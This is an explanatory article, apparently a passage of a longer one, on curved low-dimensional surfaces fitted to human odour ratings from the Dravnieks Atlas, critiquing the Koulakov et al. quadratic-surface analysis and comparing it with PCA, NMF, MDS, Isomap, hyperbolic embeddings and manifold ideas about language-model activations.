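# Curved low-dimensional surfaces in human odour ratings and in the internal representations of AI models

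## Odour profiles, activation vectors and the idea of a manifold

Smell researchers can describe an odour by a list of numbers, one for each word that people might apply to it. An artificial neural network, the kind of trained program behind current AI systems, also computes lists of numbers for a word, an image or a molecule. A list of n numbers fixes a point in a space of n dimensions. Many such points form a cloud, which may spread in every direction, break into clumps or lie close to a curve or a bent surface.

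*In search of the structure of human olfactory space* (Koulakov, Kolterman and colleagues, 2011) describes a curved two-dimensional surface fitted to human descriptions of 144 odorants (substances that have a smell). The researchers concluded that the space of odour perception is continuous, curved and low-dimensional. Other researchers have since reported curved shapes inside language models. How far the reasoning about smell applies to these models depends on what the points represent in each case, and on a few ideas from geometry and statistics.

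### How an odorant becomes a point

All the odour data come from Dravnieks (1985), *Atlas of odor character profiles*, which collected the judgements of a large panel for ASTM, an American standards organisation that wanted reference odours of known character. The introduction to ASTM's *Atlas of Odor Character Profiles* (1992), the same volume under a later catalogue date, describes the procedure. The project's staff dissolved each odorant in a nearly odourless solvent, at a strength that made the smell noticeable but not too strong. They soaked balsa wood chips in the solution and sealed them in small aluminium packets. Each panellist opened a packet, smelled it and scored 146 descriptors from 0 (not applicable) to 5 (highly appropriate). The descriptors include "fruity", "floral", "sickening", "wet dog" and "burnt rubber". The form separated similar words and mixed pleasant ones with unpleasant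 ones so that panellists would consider each word by itself.

Two figures summarise the panel's scores for each pair of odorant and descriptor. The percentage of usage is the share of panellists who gave the descriptor a score above 0, and the second figure is the sum of all scores as a percentage of the highest possible sum. ASTM prefers the geometric mean of the two, which it calls the "percentage of applicability". For example, if 60 of 120 panellists mark "fruity" for an odorant and their scores add up to 150, usage is 50%, the summed score is 25% of the possible 600, and applicability is √(50 × 25), or about 35%. Koulakov and colleagues used the percentage of usage.

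The 146 percentages for one odorant are its odour profile, which is a point in a space of 146 dimensions. The profile describes a whole panel, so a usage of 50% for "fruity" means that half the panel chose the word, not that anyone found the smell half fruity. Some of the smooth gradation between profiles may therefore come from disagreement among people rather than from gradation in what each of them smelled.

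According to Zarzo's *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size* (2011), the Atlas covers 160 samples: 144 single compounds, 15 oils and mixtures, and one blank. Six of the 144 repeat other compounds at a higher concentration, leaving 138 distinct molecules. ASTM puts the panel at 120 to 140 people, while Koulakov and colleagues put it at about 150. ASTM estimates that applicability values vary by about four percentage points when a large panel profiles the same odour again. Zarzo set all values under 4 to zero, which left only zeros in six of the 146 columns. He also dropped "cheesy" because its values matched those for "caraway" in every sample, evidently a mistake in the data.

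### How a word or an image becomes a point

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table inside the model holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vectors it needs. These are token embeddings. More generally, an embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, a sentence or a molecule. (Mathematicians use the same word for something else, a smooth map that places one shape inside a larger space.)

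The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds a correction to a token's vector, computed partly from the vectors of other tokens in the text. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of the model at one layer and one token as a vector in a space of d dimensions, where d is the same at every layer. Such a vector is an activation, meaning the numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A common value of d is 4,096.

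A word has one token embedding but many activations. The embedding table supplies the same vector for "bank" in a text about rivers and in a text about loans, and the layers then turn it into different vectors depending on the context. A vision network starts from pixels instead of a vocabulary table, but its layers also produce vectors, so an image becomes a point at whichever layer the researcher examines. Networks that predict smells from chemical structure represent molecules as points in the same way. In *A deep position-encoding model for predicting olfactory perception from molecular structures*, the learned odour space consists of the outputs of the network's penultimate layer, with one point per molecule.

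In its last step, a language model turns a vector into a prediction of the next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that token y follows text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Here λ(x) is the vector the model computes for the text, γ(y) is the vector it stores for the token, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Directions in the space therefore have a clear meaning, at least at this step, because a token becomes more likely the further λ(x) extends in the direction of γ(y).

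Odour profiles and activations differ in ways that affect any fit. People chose and named the 146 coordinates of an odour profile, whereas training fixes the coordinates of an activation and leaves them unlabelled. The Atlas also has only 144 single-compound profiles, but an experimenter can run a network on millions of inputs.

### Manifolds and their dimensions

A strip of paper bent into the shape of a C extends in three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, one for the position along the C and one for the position across the width.

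The strip is a manifold, which is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat when seen closely enough at any point. In *Manifold learning*, Meila and Zhang (2023) define this precisely. Every point has a patch around it that a smooth map with a smooth inverse turns into a patch of ordinary d-dimensional space, and where two patches overlap, converting between their maps' coordinates must also be smooth. One map can cover the whole strip, but a sphere needs at least two. The number d is the same for every patch and is called the manifold's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies on it. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in which the data are recorded, such as 146 descriptors or 4,096 activation values.

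Meila and Zhang use ethanol to illustrate the difference between ambient and intrinsic dimension. The molecule has nine atoms, and each atom's position takes three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 27. Most of the variation in these positions comes from two groups of atoms that rotate against the rest. Two angles describe the rotations, so the intrinsic dimension is 2.

The dimension of a shape's linear span, the smallest flat subspace that contains it, lies between these two numbers and is easy to confuse with either. The bent strip spans three dimensions, one more than its intrinsic dimension, and the gap can be far larger. A single number t describes the curve with coordinates (t, t², t³, …, tⁿ), but the curve spans n dimensions for any n. A large span does not in itself make a shape complicated. Meila and Zhang cite a theorem of Whitney that every d-dimensional manifold can be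 rearranged to fit into a space of 2d dimensions.

The tangent plane at a point on the strip is the flat plane that touches the strip there and runs in the same directions. A d-dimensional manifold has a d-dimensional tangent space instead. Curvature measures how quickly the tangent plane turns as the point moves. If the C has a radius of 10 cm, the gap between the strip and the tangent plane is about half a millimetre at 1 cm from the point of contact, and about 12 mm at 5 cm. Close to the point of contact, the gap grows as the square of the distance. Koulakov and colleagues used a second-order polynomial for their surface, which can follow this kind of bending.

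Once the paper is bent, the distance between two points also depends on whether it is measured straight through the air or along the paper. If the C makes three quarters of a circle, its ends are about 14 cm apart through the air and 47 cm apart along the paper. In the ethanol example, only the path along the manifold corresponds to a physical change, since most points on the straight line between two configurations are impossible molecules.

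To infer a manifold from separate data points, a researcher has to assume smooth sampling, meaning that the points cover the manifold densely and without gaps, corners or changes of dimension. The density required depends on the manifold's curvature and even more on its intrinsic dimension. *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) analyses how accurately nearby samples recover the true tangent space, given the manifold's local shape and how the samples are distributed on it. A regular grid of 144 points has 12 points per side in two dimensions, about five in three and fewer than two in ten. Meila and Zhang's picture of the ethanol surface, which has only two dimensions, uses 50,000 configurations.

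### Principal component analysis and variance accounted for

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the best flat approximation to a cloud of points. The analyst subtracts the mean from every point and finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first d of these directions, or principal components, span the flat d-dimensional subspace with the smallest total squared distance to the centred points.

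Take four invented odorants with only two descriptors, "fruity" and "sweet", and usage percentages of (20, 30), (30, 20), (60, 70) and (70, 60). The mean is (45, 45), and the squared distances from it add up to 3,400. Most of the spread lies along the diagonal on which both descriptors rise together. Replace each point by its nearest point on that diagonal, and the squared errors add up to 200. The share of the spread that remains is 3,200/3,400, or 94%. This share is the variance accounted for, and the definition works for curved shapes as well as flat ones:

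variance accounted for = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the points to the shape) / (sum of squared distances from the points to their mean)

PCA does worse when the points follow a curve. For example, the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) lie on the parabola y = x². Their squared distances from the mean add up to 10 horizontally and 14 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is the vertical axis. It accounts for 14/24, or 58%, of the variance and gives the two ends of the curve the same value. The parabola accounts for 100%, also with a single coordinate, x. But a curve that zigzags through every point of a shapeless cloud would reach 100% too. A fair comparison between flexible and flat shapes has to correct for this advantage, for instance by testing each shape on points left out of the fit.

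### The manifold hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Without further conditions, almost any finite dataset would satisfy it, because a surface that can fold arbitrarily tightly can pass near any finite set of points. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), Charles Fefferman, Sanjoy Mitter and Hariharan Narayanan therefore fix the dimension, the permitted error, the volume and the "reach", which limits how tightly the manifold may bend or fold back on itself. They then look for an algorithm that can determine from a limited number of samples whether such a manifold exists. Meila and Zhang judge that such tests are not yet practical, because the user would have to know or estimate these values beforehand.

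Work on neural networks has mostly started from a different idea, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space", a wording that *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces to Elhage and co-workers in 2022. A feature is, roughly, any property of the input that a researcher can look for in the activations. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", so one direction represents gender. Mackey and colleagues write an activation as a sum, h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …, in which h is the activation, each c is the fixed direction of one concept, and each a is the positive amount of that concept in the input. Only a few terms appear for any one input. "Paris", for example, might combine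 directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by adding them together in overlapping directions. The overlaps cause little interference as long as the directions are nearly at right angles and few features occur at once.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use it to search for the individual features that superposition has mixed together.

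Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has its own direction, from a weak form, that some features do. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form is hard to refute. Curved structure may be a counterexample to the strong form. A straight line suits a concept that only runs from less to more, but the days of the week form a cycle. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. A circle keeps every day next to both of its neighbours, but it spans two dimensions, neither of which represents the weekday on its own. A concept manifold is the curve or surface that a concept traces in activation space as its value changes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses "manifold hypothesis" for the claim that language models place ordered concepts on such shapes,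 which is narrower than the claim about data in general.

### Two separate questions

The odour result could carry over to AI models in two ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. First, the geometry of human odour perception might reappear in the embeddings of odorants that smell-prediction models learn. These models usually learn from human descriptions, so a match could come from the descriptions alone. A match would also not be evidence of how a language model arranges weekdays or numbers. Second, the method used on the odour ratings might reveal the true structure of activations of any kind. This method fits a curved surface with few coordinates and judges it by the variance it accounts for.

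## How the curved surface was fitted to human odour ratings

Koulakov, Enikolopov and Rinberg first fitted a curved surface to the Atlas profiles in a 2009 preprint, *The structure of human olfactory space*, which gave most of the percentages found in the 2011 paper. The 2011 paper, with Kolterman as an additional author, adds a test on mixtures.

### Scaling the profiles

Before fitting the surface, Koulakov and colleagues divided each profile by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They wanted to remove differences in perceived intensity or concentration and keep only the proportions among the descriptors. For example, a profile with only two descriptors and usage percentages of (20, 30) has a length of about 36, so it becomes (0.55, 0.83). A profile of (40, 60) becomes the same point. This scaling puts all 144 points on a sphere of radius 1, and the sphere's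 curvature may contribute to the curvature of the fitted surface.

The researchers also tried other definitions of length, which give more weight to the largest entries, and other measures of the panel's response. The conclusions held over a wide range, although the fits worsened when the largest entries dominated.

The researchers projected the points onto their first three principal components, which account for 52% of the variance. From one direction, the points cluster around a C shape, like a bent strip of paper seen edge-on, which suggested a curved two-dimensional surface. They used the projection only for visualization and fitted the surface in all 146 dimensions.

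### The formula and the fit

The formula for the surface is a second-order polynomial:

p = A + Σ Bₐxₐ + Σ Cₐᵦxₐxᵦ

With two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, it becomes

p = A + B₁x₁ + B₂x₂ + C₁₁x₁² + C₁₂x₁x₂ + C₂₂x₂²

Here p is a point on the surface, and the two coordinates give its position. Each capital letter stands for a list of 146 numbers, one per descriptor, and the lists are the same for all odorants. A sets where the surface lies, the B terms describe a flat plane through A, and the C terms bend the plane. If every C is zero, the best fit is the same as that of PCA. For example, the parabola y = x² can be written in this form with only one coordinate, using A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1).

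The researchers estimate the surface and each odorant's position on it together, by minimising the total squared distance between the 144 profiles and these positions. They use the conjugate gradient method, which lowers this total in repeated steps and chooses each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. At the minimum, each odorant sits at the point on the surface nearest its profile.

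Fitting the surface and the odorants' positions on it together is harder than fitting either alone. With the positions fixed, each descriptor needs only an ordinary regression on the five terms x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and with the surface fixed, each odorant needs only a search over its two coordinates. When both are unknown, the model multiplies unknown coefficients by unknown coordinates. The error can then have several local minima, and a method that only moves to lower error may stop at any of them.

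The fit of such a surface depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. *Greedy construction of quadratic manifolds for nonlinear dimensionality reduction* (Schwerdtner and Peherstorfer, 2024) illustrates this with 20 points on a parabola. A common method uses the leading principal component as the coordinate and then adds a quadratic correction. It fails here because the leading component merges the parabola's two arms, and no later correction can separate them. The formula reproduces all 20 points exactly when the horizontal axis is the coordinate instead. Koulakov and colleagues relate their first coordinate to the first principal component and their second to a combination of the second and third, but their fit can adjust each odorant's position.

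The resulting surface accounts for 56% of the variance in the full data. The first three components contain 52% of the total variance, and the surface accounts for 94% of that, or about 49 percentage points. The other 7 points come from the remaining dimensions, into which the surface also extends.

The paper also reports this result as a correlation. After subtracting each descriptor's average, the ratings and their positions on the surface correlate at 0.75 (0.75² is 56%). Without the subtraction, the correlation is higher, at 0.87, because panellists use some words more than others for almost every odorant, and a surface with the right averages already matches that pattern.

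### Counting the numbers in the fit

The data table has 144 × 146 = 21,024 entries. A quadratic surface with two coordinates has six vectors of 146 numbers each, or 876 numbers, plus 288 for the positions of the odorants. A quadratic surface with ten coordinates has 1 + 10 + 55 = 66 vectors, or 9,636 numbers, plus 1,440 for the positions.

| Shape | Numbers defining the shape | Numbers placing the odorants | Total | Total as a share of the data entries |
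|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 3 dimensions | 584 | 432 | 1,016 | 5% |
| Quadratic, 2 dimensions | 876 | 288 | 1,164 | 6% |
| Flat, 5 dimensions | 876 | 720 | 1,596 | 8% |
| Quadratic, 10 dimensions | 9,636 | 1,440 | 11,076 | 53% |
| Flat, 65 dimensions | 9,636 | 9,360 | 18,996 | 90% |

(A few of these numbers are redundant, since shifting, stretching or rotating the coordinates does not change the surface. For the two-dimensional quadratic surface there are six of them.)

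The two-dimensional surface therefore compresses the data, with one fitted number for every 18 entries. Its advantage over three flat components (56% against 52%) is less clear. The surface uses one fewer coordinate per odorant but about 150 more fitted numbers overall, so some of the four-point difference may come from its greater flexibility.

With ten coordinates, the fit uses more than half as many numbers as the data contain. With 16, the formula would have 153 vectors, more than the 144 odorants, so it could reproduce any 144 profiles exactly, even random ones. Koulakov and colleagues saw this in their own fits, which became perfect at a moderately low dimension.

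### The surface lies in five flat dimensions

Every point on the two-dimensional surface is A plus multiples of five fixed directions, B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂, so the whole surface lies in the flat five-dimensional subspace that they span through A. With ten coordinates, there are 10 + 55 = 65 such directions. Buchfink, Glas and Haasdonk (2023) prove the general version for polynomials of any degree in *Approximation Bounds for Model Reduction on Polynomially Mapped Manifolds*. Their count here would be six dimensions instead of five because they include A as a direction.

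Schwerdtner and Peherstorfer show that a quadratic surface with r coordinates cannot fit the data more closely than the best flat subspace with r + r(r + 1)/2 dimensions, whatever method places the points on the surface. PCA finds that subspace. The curved surface fitted to the odour data has two coordinates, so it lies within a five-dimensional subspace. Since it accounts for 56% of the variance, the first five principal components must account for at least that much.

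As the table shows, the five-dimensional flat shape and the two-dimensional quadratic surface both need 876 numbers, because each consists of six vectors. Each odorant has five free multipliers in the flat shape but only two on the curved surface, where the other three are fixed as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The case for a curved surface therefore depends on how closely the odorants follow these three relations. Comparing the surface's 56% with the share that five flat components reach is a direct way to judge this. The comparison with three components does not isolate the effect of the curvature.

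The surface bends within five dimensions, and the ten-dimensional version within 65. Koulakov and colleagues write that the surface "buckles into all 146 dimensions due to its curvature", so that odour percepts stay complex even if two numbers describe them. This cannot be right as a statement about linear span. Even the data span fewer than 146 dimensions, because 144 points span at most 143 dimensions around their mean.

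The remark can hold in a weaker sense. Moving along a diagonal line across a room changes all three of the room's coordinates, although the line has only one dimension. Similarly, moving along the surface may change the ratings for all 146 words, but it changes them together in a few fixed patterns. The ratings for some words hardly change, such as "apple", "rope" and "soupy", three of the six words whose values Zarzo set entirely to zero.

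### Leaving out one odorant at a time

To guard against overfitting, Koulakov and colleagues used a procedure that they call the jackknife. They removed one odorant, fitted the surface to the other 143 and measured the distance from the surface to the missing profile. Repeating this for every odorant gives a new total error. The variance accounted for by the two-dimensional surface drops from 56% to 51%, so the fit depends only slightly on any single odorant. With more coordinates, up to ten, the figure rises to as much as 81%. (The 51% should not be set against the 52% for three flat components, which comes from a fit to all the odorants.)

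The researchers then estimated how much variance comes from the limited size of the panel by resampling each entry as if 149 people had answered again. If half of all possible raters would choose "fruity" for an odorant, the result from a panel of 149 has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If one in ten would choose it, the standard deviation is about 2.5 points. Over the whole table, this sampling noise accounts for 7% of the variance. Smooth surfaces account for another 81%, and the researchers treat the remaining 12% as the most that any discontinuous features of odour space could explain.

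This subtraction is rough. Moving a left-out odorant to its nearest point on the surface also fits some of its rating noise, so the 81% may include part of the 7%, which would leave more than 12%. On the other hand, some of the remainder may come from imprecision in estimating 66 vectors from only 143 odorants. More importantly, discontinuous features need not appear in the remainder at all, because a smooth surface can pass through separate clumps of points.

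Another limit of the jackknife is that it measures only how close a new profile lies to the surface. The researchers leave the odorant out when they fit the surface, but they use all 146 of its ratings to find its nearest point. The paper calls the surfaces "predictive of responses to odorants", but the result does not show that anyone could have predicted the profile beforehand, from the molecule or from anything else.

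*On the use of the observation-wise k-fold operation in PCA cross-validation* (Saccenti and Camacho, 2015) describes the same problem for PCA. When an analyst leaves out whole rows of a table, the coordinates of a left-out row are still computed from the row itself, so the error is a reconstruction error and falls with every added component. A flat ten-dimensional subspace would absorb 10/146, or about 7%, of completely unstructured noise in a left-out profile. A curved surface is partly protected against this because an overfitted one may twist away from the left-out odorant. In the odour data, the jackknife error does stay above zero at dimensions where the ordinary error falls to zero.

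Six molecules have two profiles each, at different concentrations, which also makes the check slightly easier. When the researchers leave out one profile of a pair, the other stays in the fit, and scaling to unit length may have brought the two closer together. This affects 12 of the 144 odorants.

*Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (Owen and Perry, 2009) describes a stricter test, which leaves out some rows and some columns of a data table together and predicts the entries where they cross. For odours, an analyst could hide half the descriptor ratings for some odorants, use the other half to place those odorants on the surface, and compare the surface's values with the hidden ratings. Leaving out half the rows and half the columns worked well in the paper's simulations. A related test hides scattered single entries. In simulations with strong signals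 in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009), it chose the best number of components for all 100 datasets with uniform noise and for 97 of 100 with uneven noise. Either method would test whether the surface can predict some odour ratings from others.

### The test on mixtures

Koulakov and colleagues fitted surfaces with one to ten coordinates to single compounds, without using the 15 mixtures in the Atlas. They then found the nearest point on each surface for every mixture. The three-dimensional surface accounts for about 50% of the variance among the mixtures, roughly as much as the two-dimensional surface does among single compounds. The ratings of the mixtures and their positions on the three-dimensional surface correlate at about 0.83. With six coordinates, the surface fits mixtures almost as well as single compounds.

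The mixtures are better evidence than the jackknife in one respect, because they are a different kind of stimulus from the odorants used to fit the surface. They also indicate that the third coordinate captures something real, since a dimension that only followed noise in the single compounds would be of little use for mixtures. But the mixtures' positions, too, come from their own ratings, and there are only 15 mixtures. The Atlas also uses the same descriptors for both kinds of sample, so if people who choose "fruity" also tend to choose "sweet", this habit will bring mixtures close to the surface whatever the underlying geometry of smell.

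### The two coordinates and the molecules

Koulakov and colleagues call the two coordinates elevation and azimuth. People describe odorants at one end of the elevation scale with words such as "sickening", "putrid" and "rancid", and those at the other end with "fragrant", "sweet" and "floral". Elevation therefore resembles pleasantness, which *Predicting odor pleasantness from odorant structure* (2007) had identified as the main axis of odour perception. Azimuth runs from "etherish", "chemical" and "medicinal" to "burnt", "nutty" and "woody". Its meaning is less obvious, but the researchers suggest that it may correspond to the musical pitch that people match to a smell. They did not test this.

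Before relating the coordinates to chemistry, they had to correct for the uneven spread of the odorants, which cluster near the two ends of the elevation scale. They joined neighbouring odorants into a network of triangles and treated each edge as a spring with the same natural length. They then found a quadratic change of coordinates that relaxed the springs as far as possible, which made the density of odorants roughly uniform.

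Next they compared the new coordinates with 126 properties of each molecule, including counts of atoms and of bonded pairs and triples. An algorithm picked the property with the highest correlation and then kept adding whichever one raised the correlation most. In the preprint, Koulakov and colleagues give these values:

| Coordinate | Best single property | Correlation with one property | Correlation with five properties |
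|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | An index of how the atoms connect | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Azimuth | Water of hydration | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Five properties together account for about 46% of the variation in elevation and 22% of the variation in azimuth. The number of carbon atoms alone correlates with elevation at 0.50, and Zarzo also found a link between pleasantness and molecular size.

Some of this correlation would arise by chance, because the algorithm selects the best of many candidate properties. By a rough calculation, if the 126 properties were random numbers unrelated to smell and to each other, the best one would have a correlation of about 0.23 over 144 odorants, and the best five together about 0.45. Real properties overlap heavily, which lowers these values. The correlation for elevation is well above both. The 0.47 for azimuth is weak evidence for the researchers' proposal that the second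 coordinate reflects polarity.

Koulakov and Rinberg (2013) later reported a mapping that predicts positions on a higher-dimensional surface from molecular properties, in a conference abstract with the same title as the preprint, *The structure of human olfactory space*. They describe its predictions as accurate for "a substantial fraction" of the odorants they tested, but give no percentage.

Kepple and Koulakov (2017), in *Constructing an olfactory perceptual space and predicting percepts from molecular structure*, instead compared molecules by shape, atom type and charge. They rotated and shifted each pair of molecules to maximise their overlap, which they used as a measure of similarity. They then predicted each molecule's ratings from its structure alone, using a model trained on all the other molecules. This is a leave-one-out test, which the 2011 jackknife resembles in name. On average,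 their method predicted the Atlas ratings nearly as well as a standard set of 4,885 chemical descriptors.

### A quadratic sheet cannot close

The formula limits the shapes that a fit can find. With one coordinate, A + Bx + Cx² is a parabola or part of a straight line. The curve extends to infinity as x increases or decreases, so it cannot form a circle. With two coordinates, the formula gives a sheet that also extends without limit, so it can form a trough or a saddle but not a sphere or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut).

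This can happen even when the fit accounts for most of the variance. For example, the seven days of the week can be placed at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Thursday at the bottom and the gap between Sunday and Monday at the top. The parabola y = 4x² − 1.6 accounts for about 90% of the variance of these points, but it puts the neighbouring days Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, as a straight line would.

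Adding a second coordinate removes the error, because a flat plane is a special case of the two-dimensional formula and contains the whole circle. The variance accounted for reaches 100%, but the dimension is wrong, since the fit uses two coordinates for a shape whose intrinsic dimension is 1. Likewise, a torus has an intrinsic dimension of 2 but needs at least three coordinates for an exact fit. The open shape of the fitted odour surface therefore comes from the formula, and the fit could not have revealed a closed surface.

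### Closeness to the surface and coverage of it

Koulakov and colleagues also argue that odorants "densely sample" the two-dimensional surface. The variance accounted for cannot support this claim, because it measures only how close the points lie to the surface, not how they are spread along it. If five points lie within a centimetre of one end of a metre rule and five within a centimetre of the other, a straight line accounts for nearly all their variance, even though most of the line has no points near it.

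The odorants gather near the two ends of the elevation scale. The spring procedure spaces their coordinates more evenly, but it doesn't move any profile in the space of ratings or add odorants in between. To show that the odorants sample the surface densely, a researcher would have to measure the gaps between neighbouring odorants along the original surface and compare them with the gaps in an evenly spread sample of the same size. In *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, Castro, Ramanathan and Chennubhotla (2013) concluded from the same 144 profiles that odours form clusters.

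*Grounding olfactory perception in language* uses more cautious wording, describing decades of research as having "approximated olfactory perceptual spaces with manifolds of relatively low dimensionality". The 2011 percentages support such an approximation. They are compatible with both a continuous range of smells and separate groups that happen to lie near one smooth sheet.

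## Other descriptions of odour data: categories, distance maps and hyperbolic space

The quadratic surface is one way to summarise odour profiles. Other researchers have described the same or similar ratings as ten categories, a map that preserves distances, or a region of hyperbolic space. Each method can produce only certain kinds of shape, so some of the differences between their results come from the methods rather than from smell.

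### Ten categories

Castro and colleagues analysed the 144 Atlas profiles with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ WH

Here A contains the ratings, with a row for each of the 146 descriptors and a column for each odorant. Each column of W is a basic profile of 146 numbers, and each column of H gives the amounts of the basic profiles in one odorant. None of the numbers may be negative. Suppose one basic profile has 60 for "fruity", 40 for "sweet" and 0 for "burnt", and another has 0, 0 and 50 for the same descriptors. An odorant with weights of 1 and 0.2 on these profiles then has 60, 40 and 10.

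The algorithm starts from random numbers. It holds W fixed, finds the H with the smallest squared error and sets any negative entries to zero. It then does the same for W with H fixed, and keeps alternating between the two. Different starting numbers can lead to different answers, so the researchers ran it 250 times.

PCA also builds each profile from a few components, but its components can cancel one another. It can describe an odorant that nobody calls burnt using a component with a high value for "burnt", because another component can subtract the excess. NMF can only add its basic profiles together, so they tend to consist of a few large values and many zeros.

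Castro and colleagues settled on ten basic profiles because each further one improved the fit no more than an extra principal component improves a fit to scrambled ratings. Other criteria gave different numbers. For example, when they fitted half of the data and tested on the other half, the error was lowest with 25 profiles. The leading words in the ten profiles include "fragrant", "woody, resinous", "fruity, other than citrus", "sickening", "chemical", "minty, peppermint", "popcorn" and "lemon". Most odorants had one dominant weight, and every basic profile was dominant for some odorants. The researchers concluded that odour space is "not smoothly occupied" and that a smell may be an instance of one of several fundamental qualities.

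To check that the method itself had not created this pattern, they shuffled the ratings in three ways: across the whole table, among the descriptors of each odorant, and among the odorants for each descriptor. The basic profiles from shuffled data had far fewer zeros and changed from run to run, whereas the real data gave nearly the same groups every time.

These controls show that the ratings contain stable correlations, but not that the odorants form separate groups, because shuffling would also destroy the correlations in ratings that lie on a smooth surface. A better control would be to apply NMF to artificial profiles spread evenly over a smooth surface and check whether ten stable groups also appear.

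Distinct categories might well appear even if odours vary continuously. The spectrum of light has no gaps, yet most wavelengths suit one colour word, such as "green" or "blue", better than any other. Each basic odour profile could likewise cover one stretch of a continuous range, an arrangement known as tiling. Sorting the odorants by their largest weight, as the researchers did, also makes any table look more categorical. If the ten weights were independent random numbers from an exponential distribution, the largest would make up 29% of the total on average.

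Another weakness of the picture of separate clusters is that it can show a wide gap where the ratings have none. Castro and colleagues drew it with stochastic neighbour embedding, which places similar items close together on a plane, and identified ten clusters of odorants by eye. They measured the similarity of two odorants by the share of NMF runs that put them in the same group. If a border between groups falls in the same place in every run, two odorants on either side of it have a similarity of zero, even when their profiles are almost the same.

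With only two basic profiles, one pleasant and one unpleasant, most odorants instead lie along a continuum that resembles the first principal component. The same method therefore supports either description, depending on how many basic profiles the analyst allows.

### Maps that preserve distances

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from the distances between items. It places the items in a space with a chosen number of dimensions so that the distances on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. For 144 odorants there are 10,296 pairs to match. Ghaninia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperbolic odorant mixtures as a basis for more efficient signaling*, a study of flower scents and bees, give a standard formula for the error:

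L = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Here dᵢⱼ is the original distance between items i and j, and d̂ᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. This version is called metric MDS. Non-metric MDS preserves only the rank order of the distances, as closely as possible, so it is less sensitive to the scale people use for their ratings.

Unlike the quadratic fit, MDS does not produce a surface in the space of ratings. It therefore does not predict a rating profile for each position on its map, and variance accounted for cannot be calculated for the map as it is for the quadratic surface.

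The result of MDS also depends on which distances the analyst supplies. Straight-line distances between points on the C-shaped strip of paper reproduce the C, while distances along the paper produce a flat strip.

Isomap estimates distances along the manifold from the data. It links each point to its near neighbours, takes the length of the shortest route through these links as the distance between any two points, and passes these distances to MDS. *DeepNose* (2024) used Isomap to build a three-dimensional map from odour labels, discarding long links between molecules as unreliable. The main axis of the map corresponded to pleasantness.

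Kepple and Koulakov applied Isomap to three databases in which experts had described molecules in words. They defined the distance between two molecules as 1 − n/√(ab), where a and b are the numbers of words for each molecule and n is the number they share. For example, if two molecules have four and nine words and share three, the distance between them is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Molecules that share no words are always 1 apart, however different they smell. Distances measured along routes through intermediate molecules can distinguish between such pairs, provided that the long direct links are removed.

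The researchers then tried to recover the words for each molecule from its neighbours on the map. Performance began to level off at about six dimensions:

| Database | Molecules | Vocabulary | Molecules recovered with at most one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavornet | 750 | 197 words | 91% |
| Arctander | 3,102 | Prose, searched for 580 words | 86% |
| GoodScents | 3,554 | 580 words | 84% |

Kepple and Koulakov describe the result as a "6D continuous manifold". The recovery test shows that six coordinates retain most of the information in the labels. It does not test continuity, because molecules in tight, separate clusters would also have neighbours with the same labels, and the test would recover those labels just as easily. The map is also derived from the same labels that the test recovers.

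Isomap assumes smooth sampling. When points form separate groups, its network of short links breaks into pieces. The analyst must then drop some groups or add longer links between them, and the finished map may not show the gaps.

### Hyperbolic space

MDS can also place points in a curved space. In hyperbolic space, the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle with a radius of 10 units has a circumference of about 63 units on a flat plane, where the formula is 2πr, but about 69,000 units on a standard hyperbolic plane, where it is 2π sinh r. Bending a strip of paper does not produce this kind of curvature, because bending leaves all distances along the paper unchanged and no flat sheet has the distances of a hyperbolic plane.

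Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk*, use a model that draws the entire hyperbolic plane inside a circle of radius 1. The distance between two points z₁ and z₂ is

d(z₁, z₂) = arcosh(1 + 2|z₁ − z₂|² / ((1 − |z₁|²)(1 − |z₂|²)))

where |z| is a point's ordinary distance from the centre of the drawing, and arcosh(x) = ln(x + √(x² − 1)). Near the edge, the terms in the denominator approach zero, so small steps on the drawing become long distances. Points drawn 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 from the centre are really 1.1, 2.9 and 5.3 units away.

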